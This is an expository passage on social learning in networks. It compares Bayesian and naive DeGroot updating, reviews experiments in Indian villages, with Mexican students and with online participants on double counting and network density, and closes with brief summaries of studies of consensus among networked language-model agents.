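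Comparing Frick and colleagues' population with Golub and Jackson's wise society would be less fair. Averagers hear exact opinions, so they don't need to know anything about tastes, whereas Frick and colleagues' agents see only a choice between two actions. But averagers are just as vulnerable to a small error that recurs every round. In the product example, beliefs change from b to 0.99b + 0.01. The DeGroot rule produces the same change if everyone gives 1 percent of her weight to a stubborn person with an opinion of 1.

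The averagers in Jadbabaie and colleagues' model learn the truth even when influence is very unequal, but they receive new signals every period. If the agents in Frick and colleagues' model also received informative signals every period, they too would end up close to the truth, as long as their error about tastes was small enough.

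## Which rules do people follow in experiments?

Whether a group learns the truth depends on how its members use information, so economists have tested which rules people follow. In a typical experiment, each participant draws a ball from one of two bags and guesses which bag it came from. She then sees some of the other participants' guesses and guesses again, and she earns money if she is right.

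The rules often lead to the same guess, so they are hard to tell apart. If all draws are equally informative, Bayesian and naive agents both start by guessing the colour they drew. In the second round, both guess the majority colour among the draws they can now infer. An experimenter therefore needs networks and signals for which the rules lead to different guesses in later rounds.

### A case where the rules disagree

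Suppose seven people want to know whether a bag contains mostly yellow or mostly blue balls. People see the guesses of everyone in their group, and there are three overlapping groups: Ruth, Sam and Tess; Tess, Uma and Vera; and Vera, Will and Yara. Each person draws one ball, which has a five in seven chance of being the bag's majority colour. Ruth, Sam and Tess draw blue and the other four draw yellow, so yellow is the best guess given all the draws.

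If everyone is naive and follows the majority of her own and her neighbours' last guesses, nobody ever changes her mind. Tess, for example, always sees three blue guesses, including her own, and two yellow ones. If everyone is Bayesian and knows the network, the guesses are:

| Round | Ruth and Sam | Tess | Uma | Vera, Will and Yara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | blue | yellow | yellow |
| 2 | blue | blue | yellow | yellow |
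| 3 | blue | blue | blue | yellow |
| 4 | blue | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 5 | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |

After the second round, Vera can work out all seven draws. Tess stuck with blue although she had seen Uma and Vera guess yellow, so Ruth and Sam must both have drawn blue. Vera counts four yellow draws and three blue ones, and stays with yellow. Tess and Uma can tell from Vera's second guess only that at least one of Will and Yara drew yellow, which leaves the odds at 4 to 3 for blue. But if either Will or Yara had drawn blue, Vera would have switched to blue in the third round. When she doesn't, Tess and Uma realise that Will and Yara both drew yellow, and switch to yellow themselves. Ruth and Sam then follow Tess.

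If Ruth, Sam and Tess still guess blue after five rounds, that is therefore evidence against the Bayesian model. An experimenter can't tell from the first two rounds which rule they use.

### Villagers in Karnataka and students in Mexico City

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) used three seven-person networks chosen to distinguish the two rules. One of the networks, like the example, consists of small groups joined by shared members. In 2011, they ran 95 sessions with 665 people in 19 villages in Karnataka, India. In 2017, they ran 50 sessions with 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City.

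Each group of seven played one game on each network. Each participant's only signal was a single ball they drew, which indicated the right answer five times in seven. They saw a map of the whole network and their neighbours' guesses from all earlier rounds, so they didn't have to remember anything. Games ended at random, after six rounds on average. Villagers received a fee of 20 rupees, plus 100 rupees if their guess in one randomly chosen round was correct. Together, these came to just under a day's wage.

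The main test concerns what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a group whose members each have at least as many links inside it as outside. Ruth, Sam and Tess are a clan. If a clan consists entirely of naive agents and they ever agree, they keep their shared guess forever, whatever the rest of the network thinks. Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked at clans that had agreed on a wrong guess when Bayesian agents would later have abandoned it. They also tested three other kinds of behaviour that their model rules out for Bayesian agents:

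| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan sticks with a wrong guess that Bayesian agents would abandon | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything she sees, and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Someone responds to a neighbour who sees nothing that she doesn't | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Someone who could have worked out the majority of draws follows her neighbours away from it | 94.5% | 60.0% |

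The villagers behaved almost exactly as the naive rule predicts. The students did this much less often, but their percentages were still far above the Bayesian prediction of zero. Some of these percentages come from few cases. The first row covers 74 clans in India and only 33 in Mexico.

*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) corrects the prediction in the second row. It shows that a Bayesian agent should always copy a better-informed neighbour only if that person is also better informed than all her other neighbours. In the example, Tess and Vera both see everything Uma sees, and more. If Uma always copied Vera's last guess, she would choose yellow in the third round, when her evidence favours blue. If she always copied Tess, she would switch back to yellow a round too late. The correction affects only one position in one of the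 three networks and does not change the results of the experiment.

### How many people are Bayesian?

Chandrasekhar and colleagues also estimated what share of people follow each rule. In their model, each person is Bayesian with probability π and otherwise naive. Bayesian agents know π but not which others are naive, so they have to learn about people's types as well as about the bag.

There are 128 ways to assign the two types to seven people, and for each one the model predicts everyone's guess in every round. Chandrasekhar and colleagues allow for random mistakes and choose the π that makes the actual guesses most likely. They estimate how common mistakes are from the second round, when both types should follow the majority of the guesses they have seen. In each sample, about 13 percent of second-round guesses go against that majority, so carelessness can't explain why the samples differ.

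| | Estimated share of Bayesian agents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers, from whole games | 10% | 13 points |
| Students, from whole games | 50% | 18 points |
| Villagers, from individual choices | 10% | 11 points |
| Students, from individual choices | 40% | 27 points |

These estimates are rough. The students' estimate of 50 percent has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 86 percent. The estimates for the two samples differ by less than two standard errors, so the stuck clans are better evidence that villagers and students behaved differently. Education is one possible reason, but the samples differed in many other ways.

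The chance that everyone in a clan is naive depends strongly on π. Three randomly chosen people are all naive with probability 0.9³ = 73 percent if one person in ten is Bayesian, but 12.5 percent if half are.

The Bayesian agents in this model also never expect anyone to make a mistake, although 13 percent of second-round guesses are mistakes. By the fourth round, something that such an agent would consider impossible had happened in 58 percent of sessions. Chandrasekhar and colleagues wanted to let their Bayesian agents anticipate mistakes, but the calculation would have taken too long. They estimate that if the simplest version of the model took one second to run, the same version allowing for mistakes would take 377 million years.

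This may make people look less sophisticated than they are. Tess switches to yellow only if she trusts that Vera has correctly worked out what Ruth and Sam drew. Someone who knows that other people often make mistakes might reasonably doubt such a long chain of reasoning and rely on what she can see.

If people outside the laboratory behave like the villagers in the experiment, many could remain permanently wrong. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority rule on the real networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that are right 60 percent of the time. On average, between a fifth and a quarter of people ended up permanently wrong, and in the worst village more than 45 percent did. They suggest village meetings, which would let people hear from outside their own clan.

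### Rules between the two extremes

Participants can only correct for repetition if they know something about who sees whom. Mueller-Frank and Neri ran an experiment in which people had little information about the network. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) reports that most choices in that experiment fitted quasi-Bayesian updating, in which people treat each neighbour's choice as if it reflected only that neighbour's own information.

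Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2020) varied both the network and what participants knew about it. A map of the network is useless to someone following the DeGroot rule, but this information affected how often participants guessed correctly. The DeGroot rule still matched more individual choices than the Bayesian one did. The best description was a rule between the two, in which people give less weight to neighbours whose information overlaps but make this correction more crudely than a Bayesian agent would.

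In the earlier example, Tess naively counted Ruth's signal twice. Someone who partly corrects for the repetition might count it one and a half times. An experiment that compares only the two extremes would have to classify that person as one or the other.

Reviewers disagree about even the smallest networks. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment on three-person networks by Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv as consistent with Bayesian behaviour. The survey *Networks* (2016) cites later work by the same three economists as evidence that people are far from rational even in very small, simple networks. It also counts Grimm and Mengel's results among those that fit naive learning better.

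Most of these experiments let people choose between only two options. Luca Corazzini and colleagues came closer to the original DeGroot rule by letting four people exchange exact numbers to estimate the average of everyone's initial signals. According to Chandrasekhar and colleagues, the final estimates reflected double counting, much as the DeGroot rule predicts.

### More links, less learning

When people choose one after another, the naive model predicts that later people do worse in denser networks, which is easy to test. Bayesian agents, by contrast, learn the truth in both dense and sparse networks.

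Dasaratha and He tested this with 1,040 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They guessed one after another in sequences of 40. In half of the 260 sequences, each person had a 25 percent chance of seeing each predecessor's guess, and in the other half a 75 percent chance. Participants knew which probability applied but didn't see the whole network. Private signals were normally distributed, with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the state and a standard deviation of 2. Participants also saw how likely each state was given their own signal. They earned 25 cents per correct guess and received no feedback between sequences.

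Before collecting data, Dasaratha and He announced that they would compare the accuracy of the last eight people in each sequence. Someone who relies only on her own signal is right 69.2 percent of the time.

| | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the last eight people | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Gain over relying on their own signals | 8.7 points | 4.1 points |

The gain was twice as large in sparse networks. If network density had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise only about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.024). Bayesian agents could not have produced this difference. Dasaratha and He calculate that the 33rd Bayesian agent in a dense network would be right at least 96.8 percent of the time, so a sparser network could hardly improve her accuracy.

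Averaged over all 40 people, accuracy didn't differ significantly between dense and sparse networks. Dense networks helped people near the front, who would otherwise have seen very few guesses, and hurt those at the back. The naive model predicts this reversal too.

People who guessed late were about as willing to follow others over their own signals in dense networks as in sparse ones, but the evidence that persuaded them was worse in dense networks. In each condition, the last eight people made 1,040 guesses in total. They went against their own signals 138 times in sparse networks and 136 times in dense ones. If their signals were right as often as expected, about 83 percent of these departures were correct in sparse networks, compared with 66 percent in dense ones.

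In a second version of the experiment, the first 32 people saw nobody else's guesses, so their own were independent. More links now improved accuracy: the last eight people were right 72.5 percent of the time when they had a 75 percent chance of seeing each of the 32, and 68.2 percent when they had a 25 percent chance. This supports the explanation that repeated information, rather than the number of guesses, made people less accurate in dense networks.

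But these accuracies are surprisingly low. Treating every guess as independent evidence is correct in this version, so a fully naive agent would do as well as a Bayesian one. Either would be right almost 90 percent of the time with eight guesses to look at on average, and about 98 percent of the time with 24. Double counting can't explain why the participants did little better than if they had ignored everyone else.

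### Too much trust in one's own signal

Many earlier experiments point to the same tendency. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker combined data from experiments in which people choose in sequence, and found that they follow their own signals more often than they should, given how their predecessors actually behaved. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues note in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) that a later analysis with more data found the same tendency, but weaker. They also cite an experiment by Roberta De Filippis and colleagues in which people overweighted their own signals only when those signals conflicted with others' choices.

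Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2017), in *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, tested two competing explanations of people's mistakes. Their participants acted in sequence and stated their beliefs on a continuous scale, so the researchers could estimate how much weight they gave to each earlier statement. Under redundancy neglect, the third person counts the first person's signal twice and her own only once. An overconfident third person gives her own signal more weight than either of the earlier ones. The results fitted overconfidence and contradicted both redundancy neglect and the Bayesian model.

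This seems to conflict with Dasaratha and He's results, but the settings differ. When everyone sees all earlier statements, people can avoid double counting by relying on the last one. This shortcut isn't available in a random network that people can't see.

Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker (2018) compared an easy game with a hard one. In the easy game, people moved one at a time and saw all earlier choices. Many responded correctly to their predecessors, although some neglected redundancy. In the hard game, four people moved at the same time after seeing the choices of all earlier groups.

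The second game requires anti-imitation, as did the earlier example in which people spoke three at a time. If everyone announced her log-odds, a Bayesian agent in the third group would add up the second group's four announcements and subtract the first group's total three times. A naive agent would add up all eight announcements, counting each first-group signal five times.

People rarely anti-imitated. In Dasaratha and He's summary of the results, the naive model matched more choices in this game than the Bayesian model, though most choices matched neither exactly. Participants would have done much better on average if they had followed only their own signals.

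Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that the same mistake is common even in simple tasks with no network, where one source of information mechanically repeats part of another.

### When copying helps

Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues designed an experiment in which other people's choices contained no additional information. Groups of eight tried to work out whether an urn held six red and four green balls or the reverse. In each of 20 rounds, each person guessed and then saw a new draw of their own, which matched the urn's majority color 60 percent of the time. In one condition, 82 people also saw everyone else's draws. In another, 152 people saw everyone's draws and past guesses.

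People who saw the guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often than people who didn't, and they agreed with each other more. A Bayesian agent would do equally well with or without the guesses, because she would count the draws and ignore the guesses. Someone who treated the guesses as new evidence might do worse with them.

Seeing other people's guesses helped because people are bad at counting. A screen displayed all past draws, but when the numbers of red and green balls were close, people who saw only the draws chose the majority colour just 73 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for people who also saw the guesses. When one colour had been drawn much more often, people paid almost no attention to the guesses.

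Other people's guesses are useful here because each person attempts the same sum separately. If seven people each read a close count correctly 73 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 91 percent of the time. The actual mistakes were presumably not fully independent, since people also copied one another.

Agranov and colleagues describe this behaviour with a simple rule:

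P(guess red) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + γA))).

S is the number of red draws minus the number of green draws, divided by a power of the total number of draws. A is +1 if a randomly chosen member of the group guessed red in the last round, and −1 if that person guessed green. In one simulation, β is 1/2, γ is 1, and the difference is divided by the square root of the number of draws. After 19 red and 17 green draws, someone who follows this rule guesses red with probability 76 percent if the randomly chosen member guessed red, and 30 percent if that member guessed green. After 27 red and 9 green draws, these probabilities are 92 and 62 percent, so the other person's guess matters less. Like the real groups, the simulated groups learn faster when members can see one another's guesses.

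People who relied more on others when the count was close also guessed correctly more often. Among people who got three or fewer of six reasoning questions right, those who relied more on others guessed correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who relied on them less. Among the rest, the figures were 91 and 81 percent. But people chose how much to copy, so some of this gap may arise because attentive people use every source of information better.

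In another condition, people saw only their own draws and everyone's past guesses. They still learned from one another, and were more accurate in round 13 than people with no information about others were in round 20. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four. A result by Harel and colleagues suggests a similar pattern in the long run for Bayesian agents, since larger groups gain little when agents see only actions. In simulations with this experiment's signals, Bayesian agents are 86 percent accurate in groups of four and 90 percent accurate in groups of eight by the last round.

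### Why copying helps in some experiments and hurts in others

| What people saw | Effect of seeing others' choices |
|---|---|
| All signals in a group of eight, with new ones every round | About 5 points more accurate |
| Only their own signals in a group of eight, with new ones every round | Faster learning |
| A random 25% of predecessors in a queue of 40 | Last eight people 8.7 points more accurate |
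| A random 75% of predecessors in a queue of 40 | Last eight people 4.1 points more accurate |
| All earlier groups, when four people move at a time | Less accurate than if they had ignored others |

Copying does harm when it repeats early signals and nothing else corrects them. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, new draws arrived every round, and in the main comparison everyone could check the guesses against the full record. People in the four-at-a-time game had no such record and had to reconstruct the earlier signals from the choices, but few managed the necessary subtraction.

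Piotr Evdokimov and Umberto Garfagnini ran a similar repeated game with pairs and found that seeing the other person's guesses made no significant difference. Agranov and colleagues take this as a sign that group size matters. Someone who sees seven other people's guesses can get a rough idea of the majority view, which a single partner's guess can't provide.

People can also rely on others too little and still count some of them too often. The last eight people in Dasaratha and He's dense networks went against their own signals 13 percent of the time. Bayesian agents in their place would have done so at least 27 percent of the time, because their signals were wrong in 31 percent of cases and they would have corrected nearly all of these. The participants therefore gave others too little weight overall, but much of that weight went to the same few early guesses, which reached them through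 many different people. Copying more would have helped them only if they had also become better at choosing whom to copy.

### What these experiments leave open

Most of the groups were small. Golub and Jackson's theorem about wise societies concerns what happens as each person's influence shrinks to zero, which is impossible in a group of seven. Even if the seven people in Chandrasekhar and colleagues' experiment had pooled their signals perfectly, they would have been wrong 11 percent of the time. Such experiments can help identify the rule people follow, but predictions for large societies still come from theory.

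The games were also short. Two villages that mostly ignore each other can take hundreds of rounds to agree under the DeGroot rule, and in Frick and colleagues' model small misunderstandings take about a hundred rounds to grow into a large error. A game of six or even 20 rounds would not show either effect. People might also change their rule over a longer period, especially if they found out how often they had been wrong. Dasaratha and He's participants learned nothing about their accuracy until the end.

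Participants also knew how reliable everyone's signals were, because they had seen the bags or read the exact probabilities on a screen. But a farmer who hears that her neighbour likes a new seed has to judge how good his evidence is, and the two may want different things from a seed. The experiments leave out both difficulties to isolate how people handle repetition, so they may understate how much people misjudge one another in ordinary life.

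Rejecting the Bayesian model doesn't establish the DeGroot rule either. In games like these, people also follow the majority if they treat each neighbour's guess as a separate signal and add up the log-odds, so the villagers in Karnataka could have been using either rule. But when people exchange exact beliefs and new signals keep arriving, adding up log-odds can make everyone certain of a false state, even in networks where DeGroot averaging leads to the truth.

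### Networks of language models

Two studies tested whether language models follow the DeGroot rule when they exchange messages. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had networks of 20 agents discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents usually came close to agreement, at about the speed the rule predicts. But the rule correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against only 32 percent of the time, no better than chance, because the outcome depended mostly on the subject and the model's own leanings. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents noisy numerical signals and studied cases where the agents kept some weight on their initial estimates, which the DeGroot rule doesn't require. In those cases, the group's estimate tracked an influence-weighted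 average of the signals fairly well (R² = 0.74), although the researchers' software decided whose messages each agent saw.
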